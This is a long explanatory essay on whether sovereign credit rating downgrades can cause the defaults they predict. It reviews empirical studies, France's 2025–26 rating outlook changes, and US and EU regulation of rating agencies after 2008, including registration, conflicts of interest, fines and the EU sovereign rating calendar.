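Aizenman and his co-authors studied 26 EU countries month by month from January 2005 to August 2012. They measured risk by the price of credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance against a government's default. After controlling for share prices, oil and commodity prices, global market uncertainty and lasting differences between countries, they found that an upgrade lowered the price by about 45 basis points on average, or $45,000 a year to insure $10 million of debt.

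The response varied widely around this average. Before the crisis, it was modest and similar across countries. During the crisis it rose sharply, most of all in Greece, Italy, Ireland, Portugal and Spain. Prices hardly responded when ratings were above A, but responded strongly around BB+, just below investment grade, and most strongly at the very bottom of the scale. The strong response around BB+ fits the explanation that rules on what funds may hold were forcing sales. The strong response in the crisis countries fits the models in which creditors close to panic overreact to public signals, but it could also mean that more bad news arrived in those months than the control variables captured.

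Gärtner and Griesbach (2017), in *Rating Agencies, Self-Fulfilling Prophecy and Multiple Equilibria?*, went further and estimated both how interest rates and other economic variables affected ratings and how ratings in turn affected interest rates during the crisis years 2009 to 2011. The effect of ratings on interest rates was nonlinear and strong enough to permit multiple equilibria. In the good equilibrium, ratings are excellent, interest rates are low, and a country returns to the same position after a small shock. A second equilibrium is unstable and marks a threshold, like the tipping point of 30 per cent in the S-shaped example. A country that crosses it slides towards an "insolvency trap".

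An example with invented numbers shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose each extra percentage point of interest lowers a country's rating by 1.5 notches. Near the top of the scale, losing a notch adds only 0.2 points to the interest rate. A one-notch downgrade then leads to a further fall of 0.3 notches, which leads to another of 0.09, and the falls keep shrinking until the total levels off at about 1.4 notches. Further down the scale, losing a notch adds a full point, so each downgrade leads to another 1.5 times as large, and the rating keeps falling until nobody will lend to the country.

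Gärtner and Griesbach conclude that countries should stay "well within the A segment" of the scale to be safe. But their threshold depends on how strongly ratings respond to interest rates and interest rates to ratings, and the identification problem can exaggerate both effects. If the same bad news lowers the rating and raises the interest rate, each seems to respond more strongly to the other than it really does. The estimates could then show a threshold where none exists.

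Other evidence from these years allows the same two readings. In a study of 50 countries, Aizenman and colleagues found that by 2010 insurance against default in the weaker euro countries cost far more than their economic condition could explain. That gap could have come from a sudden jump to a bad equilibrium, or from lenders correctly foreseeing that public finances were about to get much worse. Greece did default in 2012, the first EU country to do so, but a single case can't show whether better ratings would have prevented it. The crisis eased after the European Central Bank (ECB) offered in 2012 to buy the bonds of troubled members on certain conditions. Thresholds estimated from earlier data may therefore exaggerate the danger today.

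### Natural experiments

The most convincing studies examine cases where an accident or a rule changed a rating, or its legal force, but the borrower itself had not changed.

In February 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission certified a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service, so that its ratings counted under the rules on what institutions may hold. Dominion had already been rating many of the same firms, so certification gave investors no new information. Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, found that bond yields nevertheless moved in the direction implied by Dominion's ratings. Each notch by which Dominion rated a firm above the other agencies lowered the firm's cost of debt by about 39 basis points. The effect was larger near the boundary of investment grade, where the rules matter most. This is good evidence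 that regulatory reliance on ratings affects prices by itself. But it concerns firms, and mainly the benefit of a better rating, so it does not show how much a sovereign downgrade costs.

*The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (Almeida, Cunha and colleagues, 2017) tested more directly whether downgrades themselves do damage. A government's rating acts as a ceiling on the ratings of its country's firms, so a sovereign downgrade often pulls down the stronger firms at the ceiling but spares weaker firms already rated below it. If the damage came from the recession or budget crisis behind the downgrade, the weaker firms should have suffered at least as much, but they suffered less.

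The researchers matched the 73 firms they found at the ceiling with lower-rated firms from the same country and year that were similar in size, investment, debt, foreign sales and exposure to government spending, among other things. In the year of the sovereign downgrade, firms at the ceiling cut their investment from 26.6 to 17.7 per cent of capital, a fall of 8.9 percentage points. The comparison firms cut theirs by 2.6 points. The difference is about 6.4 points, and a correction for imperfect matches raised the estimated effect to 8.9. Bond yields also rose more for firms at the ceiling. There was weaker evidence that these firms borrowed less and issued more shares.

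The effects seemed stronger when the downgrade changed how much capital banks needed, which suggests that regulation is one of the channels, but Almeida and his colleagues caution that 73 firms are too few to be sure. Most of the downgrades also came during or after financial crises, when a firm that lost access to bond markets could not easily raise money elsewhere, so the estimates describe the added effect of a downgrade in bad times. They establish that downgrades harm the economy. That harm could plausibly weaken the government's own solvency, but this study did not measure whether it does.

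An accident in 2011 came close to testing the effect of a sovereign downgrade. On 10 November, S&P sent some subscribers a message indicating that it had lowered France's AAA rating. It had not decided to do so, and it corrected the message within about two hours. French yields rose that day. No change in France's finances had prompted the message, so the effect of the apparent downgrade is easier to separate from that of bad fiscal news. But Italy's borrowing costs had passed 7 per cent the day before and lenders were already nervous about the whole euro area, so French yields may have risen anyway. Investors also had reason to believe the message, and S&P did downgrade France two months later. At best, the episode shows how prices respond in the first hours to a downgrade that investors half expect. The correction came too soon for any effect on France's budget to appear.

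### A five-point experiment on consumers

The evidence closest to the random selection in the Oak School experiment comes from household credit. Lenders judge American consumers partly by a credit score, which can fall when other lenders check a person's record. Under one scoring rule, several checks count as one if they fall within 14 days. Two people can therefore make the same applications and have the same credit report, but one gets a lower score because the second check came a day later. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) compares people on either side of the 14-day line, a method known as regression discontinuity.

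One extra counted inquiry lowered the score by five points on average. Among people who already had serious payment problems on file, the default rate over the next two years rose by 3.2 percentage points, while among people with clean records it did not change. Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13 per cent of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling for people with earlier payment problems. If those with lower scores default 10 percentage points more often than those with higher scores, at least 1.3 of those points come from the score itself, and the rest may reflect real differences between the borrowers.

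This is the strongest evidence that a grade can cause the default it predicts, and it fits the idea that only borrowers already close to default are vulnerable. The size of the effect can't be applied to governments, because a household cannot raise taxes and has no central bank behind it. Governments also depend on thousands of creditors who watch one another, a danger that hardly arises for a person with a car loan.

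Duarte and Fonseca also found that a scorer's incentive to avoid causing defaults depends on how it is judged. A scorer aiming for accurate forecasts would want to limit self-fulfilling defaults. One aiming to separate future defaulters from other borrowers would not, because each default that a low score causes makes the score appear to separate them better. Suppose safer borrowers have a 10 per cent risk of default and riskier ones 20 per cent, and a low score raises the riskier group's risk to 25 per cent. The gap between the groups widens from 10 to 15 percentage points, so the score separates them better. But the average squared error of an honest forecast for the riskier group rises from 0.16 to 0.1875, because a 25 per cent risk leaves more uncertainty than a 20 per cent risk. Ratings only rank borrowers, so users naturally judge agencies by how well they separate defaulters from the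 rest, and this rewards agencies for harmful scores.

### The United States after Fitch's downgrade

Fitch lowered the United States from AAA to AA+ on 1 August 2023. *Investigating the Impact of US Sovereign Credit Rating Downgrade* (Jev, 2024) looked for an effect on the shares of Apple, Microsoft and Amazon. Jev estimated how each share normally moved with the S&P 500, a broad index of US shares, and measured how far it departed from that pattern over 11 trading days around the announcement. The cumulative departures were −5.8 per cent for Apple, −5.5 per cent for Microsoft and +9.7 per cent for Amazon, none of them statistically significant.

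The test had little chance of finding an effect. The method subtracts movements in the index, which would also have fallen if the downgrade had lowered all share prices. The test also covered only three shares, and their prices swung widely. The largest daily departures came on 4 August, when Apple fell by 4.3 per cent and Amazon rose by 8.8 per cent relative to their usual pattern. Both companies had published quarterly results the evening before. With swings this large in so few shares, even a departure of nearly 6 per cent was not statistically significant.

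A downgrade nevertheless probably has a small effect in the United States. The government borrows in dollars, which its own central bank can create, so lenders need not fear that it will run out of them. Banks and foreign governments hold its bonds as reserves and have few alternatives of comparable size. Frightened investors tend to buy US government bonds, even when the United States is the source of the trouble. After S&P's downgrade in August 2011, the first in the country's history, share prices and government bond yields both fell sharply.

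France, by contrast, borrows in euros, which it cannot create on its own. Nervous lenders can also switch from French to German bonds without taking any exchange-rate risk, as many did in October 2026.

### France, 2025–26

Fitch lowered France from AA− to A+ in September 2025, and S&P did the same in October. Moody's kept its rating at Aa3, one notch higher, but gave it a negative outlook. These downgrades did not set off a spiral. The spread between French and German government bond yields was 85 basis points at the start of September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *France gets budget warning as Fitch turns negative on rating* (2026). It had been as low as 59 at one point over the past year, according to the German market report *Frankreich-Anleihen* (2026).

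The spread then doubled within weeks. The government had no majority for its budget, a presidential election was due in the spring, and large protests over public services and living costs turned into riots in October. Euronews reported that the ten-year yield passed 5 per cent on 21 October for the first time since 2002. It reached 5.14 per cent the next day. Lenders moved before the rating agencies, none of which had changed its rating or outlook in those weeks.

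On Friday 23 October, Moody's left both France's rating and its negative outlook unchanged. According to Reuters' *French bond selloff eases as country spared ratings downgrade* (2026), Moody's assumed that France would pass a budget that reduced the deficit and that financing costs and social tensions would ease somewhat in the coming months. The assumption about financing costs was partly a forecast of how lenders would behave, and Moody's may have helped it come true by not downgrading France. On Monday the yield fell by 4.5 basis points to 4.98 per cent. A strategist at Commerzbank, a German bank, expected French bonds to gain further because Moody's had "surprisingly stayed put". But the weekend's protests had also been calmer and oil had become a little cheaper, so Moody's decision explains at most part of the fall in the yield.

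A week later, on 30 October, Fitch changed its outlook on France from stable to negative. EU rules require agencies to announce the dates of sovereign reviews in advance, and this one was not on the calendar. Fitch justified the exception by citing weaker growth, a wider deficit and higher borrowing costs since its August review. It now expected interest payments to rise from 2.5 per cent of national income in 2025 to 3.3 per cent in 2028, according to Morningstar's *Fitch Lowers France's Outlook to Negative From Stable* (2026). It also raised its estimate of the budget tightening needed to stabilise the debt, from 3.0 to 3.5 per cent of national income.

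S&P followed on 27 November, keeping the A+ rating but changing the outlook to negative. Xinhua's *S&P affirms France's sovereign credit rating, revises outlook to negative* (2026) lists rising interest expenditure among S&P's reasons, alongside slow growth and political division. S&P forecast a deficit of 5.3 per cent of national income in 2027, against the government's target of 5 per cent. It said it could downgrade France if deficits did not fall meaningfully within two years or if growth stayed below its projections for a long time. All three agencies now had a negative outlook on France.

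The reasons Fitch and S&P gave document the first half of the loop, in which higher borrowing costs make agencies more pessimistic. The second half, in which the agencies' pessimism raises borrowing costs, would widen the spread after each announcement. The table shows the spread as reported by Reuters, The Straits Times and *Frankreich-Anleihen*. The last figure comes from a December report also titled *Frankreich-Anleihen*.

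| Date in 2026 | Spread over Germany (basis points) | Rating decision |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | 85 | |
| 22 October | 175 | |
| 26 October | 161 | first trading day after Moody's left its rating unchanged |
| 30 October | about 165 | Fitch's negative outlook, late in the day |
| 10 November | 142 | |
| 20 November | 155 | |
| 27 November | 145 | S&P's negative outlook, in the evening |
| 2 December | about 139 | |

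The French spread was narrower eleven days after Fitch's announcement than on the day itself. The German financial news agency dpa-AFX reported that French yields were little changed, at 4.69 per cent, on the first trading morning after S&P's announcement. French yields rose by 0.12 percentage points on 1 December, the largest rise in the euro area, but better economic news and rising share prices were pushing up yields across the area that day. The French spread was still narrower on 2 December than before S&P's decision.

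This doesn't rule out the second half of the loop. Lenders may have expected both announcements and sold beforehand, in which case part of October's rise was a response to the agencies. The spread might also have narrowed faster without the announcements. An outlook has none of the automatic effects of a downgrade, and even a one-notch downgrade would leave France five notches above speculative grade, far from the level at which most funds have to sell.

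The loop would also be slow in France because its bonds have an average maturity of 8.5 years. S&P counted this in France's favour, according to the Hungarian news site Infostart, because higher market rates then take longer to affect the budget. If a tenth of the debt falls due each year, with debt at about 116 per cent of national income and a deficit of 5.5 per cent, France would borrow about 17 per cent of national income a year. The increase in the spread from 85 to 165 basis points would then add about 0.14 per cent of national income to the interest bill in the first year. The cost would build up over time, but it would not bankrupt a country quickly.

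French companies may be less exposed to their government's rating than the firms that Almeida and colleagues studied. In October, about €215 billion of French investment-grade corporate bonds, or about 38 per cent of the market, yielded less than comparable government bonds, up from €12 billion at the start of the year. Investors evidently treated these companies as safer than the state, whatever limits the agencies' ratings imposed. One proposed explanation is that the companies earn more than two-thirds of their revenue abroad.

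The warnings could also prove wrong because they frighten politicians into reducing the deficit. After Fitch's decision, the finance minister, Roland Lescure, said it underlined "the pressing need to pass a responsible budget before the end of the year", and after S&P's he called a responsible budget an "absolute necessity". He had been defending the same budget before either announcement, so his words are poor evidence that the agencies changed anyone's mind. The opposition parties, whose votes he needed, were unwilling to compromise before the presidential election. The budget was due back in the National Assembly in December, and the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, had not ruled out using Article 49.3 of the constitution, which lets a government pass a bill without a vote unless parliament brings the government down.

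## How did regulation after 2008 change the way ratings are made?

After the 2008 financial crisis, new laws in the United States and the European Union changed how rating agencies register, manage conflicts of interest, publish their methods and document their accuracy. Lawmakers were reacting mainly to ratings that had made risky mortgage securities look safe. The new rules hardly deal with the separate problem of feedback, where downgrading a government's debt helps to cause a default.

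### What went wrong with mortgage ratings

Banks had bundled thousands of home loans into pools and sold securities that paid investors from the homeowners' repayments. The lowest-ranking securities took the first losses, so the highest-ranking ones lost money only if many homeowners defaulted. Agencies rated the highest-ranking securities AAA. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it rated Aaa in 2006.

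One cause was that the agencies' models underestimated how many homeowners would default at the same time. Take a pool of 100 loans, each with a 10 per cent chance of default, and a security that loses money only if more than 20 of them default. If the loans default independently, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 1,200. But suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that house prices fall across the country, and that 55 per cent of the loans default if they do and 5 per cent otherwise. The average loan is as risky as before, but the security now loses money about one time in ten. *Credit Rating Agencies*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, adds that the agencies reportedly had too few staff, checked too little and failed to update their models properly, despite high profits.

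The banks that created the securities also paid for the ratings, and they could ask several agencies for a preliminary view before hiring one. This is called rating shopping, and it inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. If three agencies think 74, 78 and 82 per cent of a pool deserves AAA, and the right figure is 78, the bank hires the third agency and too much of the pool gets the top grade. Agencies also risked little in court, because American judges often treated ratings as opinions protected as free speech, and a rule exempted registered agencies from the liability that other experts face for statements in a securities prospectus.

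Generous ratings drew money into housing and may have kept house prices rising for a time. But they were wrong, because they predicted few defaults and many followed. A self-fulfilling downgrade, by contrast, turns out to be right because it helps cause the default it predicted.

### Registration

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings in 1975 to work out how much capital brokers needed, and its staff decided which agencies' ratings counted. The SEC never defined what an agency had to do to qualify, an approach the Congressional Research Service (2024) sums up as "we know it when we see it". The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced this with a formal application, and an agency now registers separately for each class of borrower. An unregistered agency may still publish opinions, but those opinions don't count under rules that require a registered agency's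 rating.

The EU went further with a 2009 regulation that made registration compulsory for agencies issuing ratings in the EU. Amendments in 2011 moved supervision from national authorities to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), and others in 2013 added rules on shareholders, government ratings and civil liability. ESMA can withdraw an agency's registration. In 2018 it fined Danske Bank €495,000 for issuing credit ratings without authorisation.

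Registration gives a regulator leverage over rating agencies. In 2013 the SEC barred Egan-Jones, a small American agency, from rating government debt and asset-backed securities as a registered agency, in a case over false statements about its experience. When the firm applied to rate them again, the SEC questioned whether it had the money and management to produce ratings "with integrity", according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026). The SEC rejected the application in August 2026. Corso (2026), in *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS*, reports that it also contained inaccurate information, this time about the firm's asset-backed business.

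Congress hoped that open registration would increase competition, but in March 2024 S&P, Moody's and Fitch still earned 91 per cent of the revenue of the ten registered agencies. More competition might not have improved ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch won business from S&P and Moody's, the two older agencies' ratings became more generous and less useful for predicting default.

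### Conflicts of interest

American law requires a registered rating agency to have written policies to "address and manage any conflicts of interest" that can arise from its business. The SEC bans some conflicts outright and allows others, including the issuer-pays model, if the agency manages and discloses them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American reform after the crisis, required the SEC to keep "sales and marketing considerations" from influencing ratings, and the SEC's rules now bar anyone who helps sell ratings from helping decide them.

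Some agencies did not follow these policies. Carrier Management (2013) reported that SEC inspectors had found four smaller agencies failing to separate analysts from the business side. The inspectors also found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own rating methods.

One of the outright bans prevents an agency from issuing or maintaining a rating at the request of a client that supplied 10 per cent or more of its net revenue in the previous financial year. Manso's case for letting borrowers pay a small continuing fee depends on no client supplying that large a share of an agency's revenue. In March 2026 the SEC (2026) refused to exempt Egan-Jones from this limit after an insurance company had asked the agency for an unexpectedly large number of ratings. The SEC had exempted smaller agencies before, but they rated commercial mortgage securities, a market with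 few issuers, and published their ratings. Egan-Jones gave most ratings of the kind the insurer requested only to the client, so outsiders could not spot an implausible one.

Egan-Jones (2026) replied that most of its clients were investors, which meant "fewer conflicts" than at agencies paid by borrowers. That is true of investors who want to avoid losses, but an insurer can prefer a higher rating because it may reduce the capital the insurer needs against a bond. The *ESMA public response annex* reproduces a press report on a study of private ratings of insurers' loans, a market of about $350 billion at the end of 2023. The study was by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of American state insurance regulators. In its original version, smaller agencies' ratings were about three notches above the association's own assessments, and larger agencies' about two. The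 association's assessments could be too strict, but the gap suggests that changing who pays for ratings does not remove the pressure for high ones as long as regulators tie capital requirements to them.

The EU has concentrated on who owns the agencies. If a shareholder with 10 per cent of an agency also owns 10 per cent of a company, or sits on its board, the agency may not issue new ratings of that company. At 5 per cent, the agency must disclose the connection. Mondo Visione's *ESMA Fines Fitch €5,132,500 For Breaches Of Conflict Of Interest Requirements* describes how one person indirectly owned 20 per cent of three Fitch subsidiaries while sitting on the boards of three companies they rated. The subsidiaries issued twelve new ratings in breach of the ban. The ban applies even to accurate ratings, so ESMA did not have to show that any of the twelve was too high.

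A comparison of company ratings complicates the case against having issuers pay for their ratings. In 2025, Huang and Wang, accounting researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, described a study of 177 accounting frauds between 1999 and 2018 at firms rated by both S&P and Egan-Jones. S&P, which the firms paid, took its first negative action on average 83 to 121 days before Egan-Jones. The researchers also added each agency's negative actions to a statistical fraud-detection model that had classified only 54 per cent of firms correctly. Adding S&P's actions increased correct classifications by 2.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for Egan-Jones's.

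S&P's lead over Egan-Jones has been attributed to its access to confidential information. Firms that pay for a rating sign confidentiality agreements, show the agency their budgets and loan contracts, and let analysts question managers in person. But S&P is also far larger than Egan-Jones, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of who pays. It is also weak evidence about mortgage securities, where a few banks supplied much of the business. It does show that banning issuers from paying for ratings could deprive investors of useful information.

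### Methods and track records

The United States and the EU both require rating agencies to publish their methods. In the United States, an agency applying for registration must file "the procedures and methodologies that the applicant uses in determining credit ratings", and a registered agency must disclose material changes to them. EU law also requires methods to be "rigorous, systematic, continuous and subject to validation based on historical experience". Since 2013, an agency that wants to make a material change to its methods in the EU must first publish the proposal and invite comments for a month.

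Neither regulator may tell an agency which method to use. Under the American statute, neither the SEC nor any state "may regulate the substance of credit ratings or the procedures and methodologies". Under the EU regulation, authorities "shall not interfere with the content of credit ratings or methodologies". These clauses keep a government from ordering a better rating for itself, but they also limit enforcement to whether an agency has published its method and followed it. ESMA fined Moody's €1.24 million in 2017, partly because Moody's had not published the method behind 19 ratings, according to WatersTechnology's *ESMA Fines Moody's €1.24M for Credit Ratings Breaches*. In 2020 ESMA fined Scope, a German agency, €640,000 in a case about failing to apply its own covered bond method systematically.

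Agencies must also document how accurate their ratings have been. The U.S. Code's *Registration of nationally recognized statistical rating organizations* requires "credit ratings performance measurement statistics over short-term, mid-term, and long-term periods". In practice, these are tables showing how many borrowers in each grade later defaulted or moved to another grade. In the EU, ESMA runs a central repository of past ratings so that outsiders can compare agencies.

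Such records are reliable only if the data are complete and correct. If an agency rated 100 companies BBB and three defaulted, leaving out two of the defaults would cut the apparent default rate from 3 to about 1 per cent. In July 2026 ESMA (2026) fined Moody's German subsidiary €2,145,000 for sending it incomplete and incorrect data, including data on past performance, over a long period. Some ratings were missing, and others still appeared although Moody's had withdrawn them. ESMA blamed the errors on negligence. The ratings on Moody's own website were correct, but anyone using the official data to compare agencies could have been misled. Moody's companies had almost 30 per cent of the EU market in 2025.

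The statistics would mean little for government ratings even if the data were perfect, because no industrial country rated by one of the three large agencies had defaulted in modern times before Greece did in 2012.

### Inspections and fines

The Dodd-Frank Act created an Office of Credit Ratings within the SEC to inspect every registered agency once a year. Inspectors must check eight matters, including whether the agency follows its own methods, how it manages conflicts of interest and how it handles complaints. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists a public report for every year, the latest from April 2026. The early reports did not name the agencies at fault, which made them less useful to investors deciding which ones to trust.

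In a 2013 investigation of sovereign ratings, ESMA found that lead analysts were relying increasingly on very junior support staff, and warned that this could lower the quality of ratings. When ESMA finds a breach, it publishes a notice, and it also fines the agency if the breach was negligent or intentional. The table draws on ESMA's *Sanctions and Enforcement* and, for the last row, the July 2026 announcement.

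| Year | Agency | Breach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | S&P | poor organisation behind the mistaken message about France | notice only |
| 2016 | Fitch | too little notice to Slovenia of a downgrade; leaks of sovereign ratings | €1.38m |
| 2017 | Moody's | unpublished methods, poorly presented ratings | €1.24m |
| 2019 | Fitch | shareholder conflicts | €5.13m |
| 2020 | Scope | own method not applied systematically | €0.64m |
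| 2021 | Moody's | shareholder conflicts | €3.70m |
| 2023 | S&P | ratings published before the issuers had announced the securities | €1.11m |
| 2024 | Scope | conflicts of interest, weak controls | €2.20m |
| 2025 | Modefinance | use of ESMA's name to suggest its approval | €0.42m |
| 2026 | Moody's | incorrect data sent to ESMA | €2.15m |

Including two smaller cases, the fines add up to about €18.5 million over twelve years. Moody's has annual revenue of more than $7 billion, so fines of this size can hardly deter it, although bad publicity and the threat of losing its registration may. The 2014 case is the most telling for sovereign ratings, because S&P was not fined for its false message about France.

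American fines have been larger but no more closely related to the quality of ratings. In 2024 six agencies agreed to pay more than $49 million because staff had discussed business in text messages that the firms did not keep, according to The DI Wire's *SEC Slaps Credit Rating Agencies with Fines Totaling $49 Million*. Inspectors need such messages to find out whether salespeople pressured analysts, but the breach itself was a failure to keep records. The SEC has since become less active in general, bringing 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2026 financial year, the fewest since 1991, according to The Straits Times' *US SEC enforcement activity plunges two years into Trump administration* (2026).

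### Civil liability

The largest payments came from lawsuits over the old mortgage ratings, under laws that predated the reforms. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle with the US Justice Department and a group of states, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017.

The Dodd-Frank Act made future lawsuits against rating agencies easier. An investor can now bring a case by alleging facts that strongly suggest the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate what it was rating. Congress also abolished the agencies' exemption from liability for ratings quoted in a prospectus. In July 2010 the agencies avoided this new liability by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. Because SEC rules required ratings in the prospectuses of publicly offered asset-backed securities, that market stopped. Within days the SEC said it would take no action against issuers who left the ratings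 out, and in November it extended this promise indefinitely.

In the EU, an investor or a borrower can claim damages if an agency broke a listed rule "intentionally or with gross negligence" and the breach affected the rating. National courts decide what those words mean. A government harmed by an honest downgrade that followed the published method would have no claim under this provision.

It is disputed whether the threat of lawsuits improved ratings. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compares ratings of American corporate bonds before and after the Act. After the Act, ratings were lower and false warnings, meaning speculative grades for bonds that did not default within a year, were more common. Bond and share prices also reacted less to downgrades, which suggests investors learned less from them. These effects were stronger in industries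 where Fitch had a small market share and the two larger agencies had more reputation to protect. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang conclude that agencies became more pessimistic to protect themselves, because an agency is blamed more for a rating that proves too high than for one that proves too low.

Huang and Wang, however, report that S&P became better at detecting fraud after 2008, while Egan-Jones did not. This is compatible with a rise in false alarms, since an agency that downgrades more readily will also catch more frauds. Huang and Wang credit S&P's improvement to its greater legal exposure, but this is doubtful because their comparison divides at 2008, two years before the Act, and the Act also applied to Egan-Jones.

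The finding on false warnings matters more for borrowers whose ratings can affect whether they default. A pessimistic rating of a sound company usually proves wrong, which eventually embarrasses the agency. But if a government needs to roll over its debt, a pessimistic rating may come true by making new borrowing more expensive. If liability pushes agencies towards caution, it could therefore make self-fulfilling downgrades more likely without making the agencies' records look worse. Nobody has tested this for governments, and the evidence from corporate bonds shows only that agencies have an incentive to be cautious.

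### Must an agency consider the effect of its own rating?

Neither the American statute nor the EU regulation requires an agency to estimate how its rating will affect the borrower. EU law comes closest by restricting when agencies may publish sovereign ratings, but those rules do not govern the grade itself.

Such a duty could require an agency to include the effect in its forecast, as S&P eventually accepted for rating triggers, which would make ratings more accurate. Or it could require the agency to choose the less harmful rating when more than one would come true. The requirement to validate methods against past experience cannot replace this second duty, because both the good and the bad rating would pass in the example of a state able to pay off 40 per cent of its creditors. But creditors who knew that an agency was trying to avoid harm might trust its good ratings less, as Holden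 and colleagues warned.

The agencies' methods for rating governments take borrowing costs into account. S&P's 2017 methodology measures the debt burden partly by interest payments as a share of government revenue. Under its 2022 methodology, Moody's uses similar ratios to judge whether debt is affordable, and separately assesses how easily a government can obtain funding. Fitch includes interest payments in a statistical model with 18 variables, and its analysts can then adjust the result for factors such as the government's access to finance. None of the three methods includes a step for working out how much of the borrowing cost comes from the agency's own rating.

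S&P has denied that such a step is needed. In August 2012 it answered Gärtner and Griesbach's estimates from the euro crisis with a commentary titled *S&P's Ratings Are Not "Self-Fulfilling Prophecies"*. The commentary argued that they had confused correlation with causation, and that the loop they described could not exist because S&P's sovereign methodology ignored spreads. Critics checked this claim against the methodology S&P had published in June 2011. One of its five main factors was a fiscal score, which depended partly on the debt burden, and S&P measured that burden partly by interest payments relative to revenue. A higher spread raises those payments, so it does affect the rating.

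S&P's statement is still true in a narrow sense, because its analysts did not include the day's spread in the score and interest payments follow the spread only with a delay. The feedback loop between spreads and ratings still operates, but more slowly.

S&P also pointed out that it had foreseen Greece's 2012 default. But it had rated Greece A or higher until January 2009, when it lowered the rating one notch to A−, so the warning was late. More importantly, predicting the default correctly does not rule out that the prediction helped to cause it. Publishing the methods did help in this dispute, because outsiders could check S&P's denials against them. In 2014 S&P claimed that its methodology mentioned none of the ten variables in a study by UniCredit, an Italian bank, but nine of them were there, some in a slightly different form or only as grounds for an adjustment.

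## Can regulation weaken the effect of a rating after it is published?

A rating moves lenders partly because it reaches all of them at once, and partly because laws and contracts oblige some of them to act on it. To limit the first effect, the EU controls when and how agencies publish sovereign ratings, but nobody has shown that these controls calm markets. The EU and the United States have both tried to limit the second by taking ratings out of their rules. They have done so in some important rules, but many others still include ratings.

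### A calendar of Fridays

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* (2013) requires a rating agency to publish a calendar of its sovereign ratings for the next twelve months at the end of each December. Every date must be a Friday. The agency must review each sovereign rating at least every six months, so it needs at least two dates a year, and it may set at most three if the government did not ask for the rating. It must release each decision after the markets close and at least an hour before they reopen, which gives investors a weekend to read the reasons before they can trade. The same rules cover outlooks, which lawmakers thought could move markets as much as ratings do. Britain kept the rules after leaving the EU, so Scope Ratings (2025) issued separate EU and UK calendars for 2026.

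The agency must also give the government its decision and main reasons during working hours, at least a full working day before publication. The previous rule required only 12 hours' notice, which could fall overnight. The notice lets officials correct factual errors, and the agency must disclose whether it amended the rating after giving notice. Until publication the decision counts as inside information, so nobody may trade on it.

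An agency may depart from its calendar only if it has to do so to meet certain other duties, and it must explain the departure in detail. Those duties include using all the relevant information it has and disclosing ratings "in a timely manner". Almost any important news could make an existing rating out of date, so the exception is broad. Fitch, for example, made an unscheduled change to France's outlook in October 2026. Under a stricter rule, lenders would trust an agency's ratings less between scheduled dates, because they would know that it could not publish a change until its next scheduled Friday.

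The agency must publish a report with each sovereign rating, setting out its assumptions and their uncertainties. If the rating has changed, the report must show how much weight each factor had, such as growth, inflation, the budget balance and external debt, and summarise the minutes of the committee that made the decision. This helps lenders tell whether a downgrade reflects new information. It doesn't remove the fear Carlson and Hale described, that other lenders will pull out anyway.

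Agencies may not include "policy recommendations, prescriptions or guidelines" in a sovereign rating, though they may cite national policies as reasons for it. S&P appears to have complied when it warned in November 2026 that persistent deficits could lead it to downgrade France, because it stated a condition without recommending a policy. The warning still clearly implied that the government should reduce its deficits. Banning such conditions would reduce the pressure on governments, but it would also hide from lenders what could lead to a downgrade.

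Lawmakers also worried that bad news about one country could spread to others, so an agency may not announce a revision of a group of countries without a report on each one. *Sovereign credit ratings and financial markets linkages*, a study of EU government bonds from before the calendar, gives some support for this concern. It found that the effects of rating announcements spread to other countries, especially from lower-rated countries to higher-rated ones.

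The same study is a useful baseline for judging the calendar, because lenders at the time had to guess when an agency would act. It found that they did not anticipate announcements one or two months ahead, but that within one or two weeks, ratings and spreads affected each other. Lenders can now look up the dates in lists such as MNI's *Sovereign Rating Review Calendar*, which covers five agencies and includes, for example, a Fitch review of Germany on 9 January 2026. If each of the five reviews a country two or three times a year, its lenders have 10 to 15 dates a year to watch.

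Fixed review dates could calm lenders by removing surprises, or they could encourage lenders to sell in the days before a review. No study seems to have measured which effect is larger. The Commerzbank strategist's surprise at Moody's decision on France in October 2026 suggests that some investors had expected a downgrade that Friday and may have sold beforehand. A proper test would compare changes in spreads in the week before scheduled reviews with changes in ordinary weeks, using announcements from before the calendar was introduced as a control. Early selling isn't always harmful. If a rise of 20 basis points takes two weeks instead of an hour, banks and funds have more time to adjust, although the government ends up paying the same.

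### Removing ratings from the rules

The calendar does not change laws that force investors to sell after a downgrade. In October 2010 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, endorsed principles for reducing reliance on ratings, and the G20 governments endorsed them a month later. The European Union's 2013 regulation quotes the principle for central banks, under which they should form their own view of the assets they accept and avoid "mechanistic approaches" that can abruptly make a bond ineligible.

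The US Congress had already ordered federal agencies, in Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, to remove references to ratings from their regulations and substitute whatever standard of creditworthiness they thought appropriate. Partnoy (2017), in *What’s (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, considers bank regulation the best example of this reform's success. Before buying a bond, a bank must now establish that the risk of default is low and that the issuer can meet its commitments for the life of the investment. The bank may look at ratings, but it must also document other evidence and make the final decision itself.

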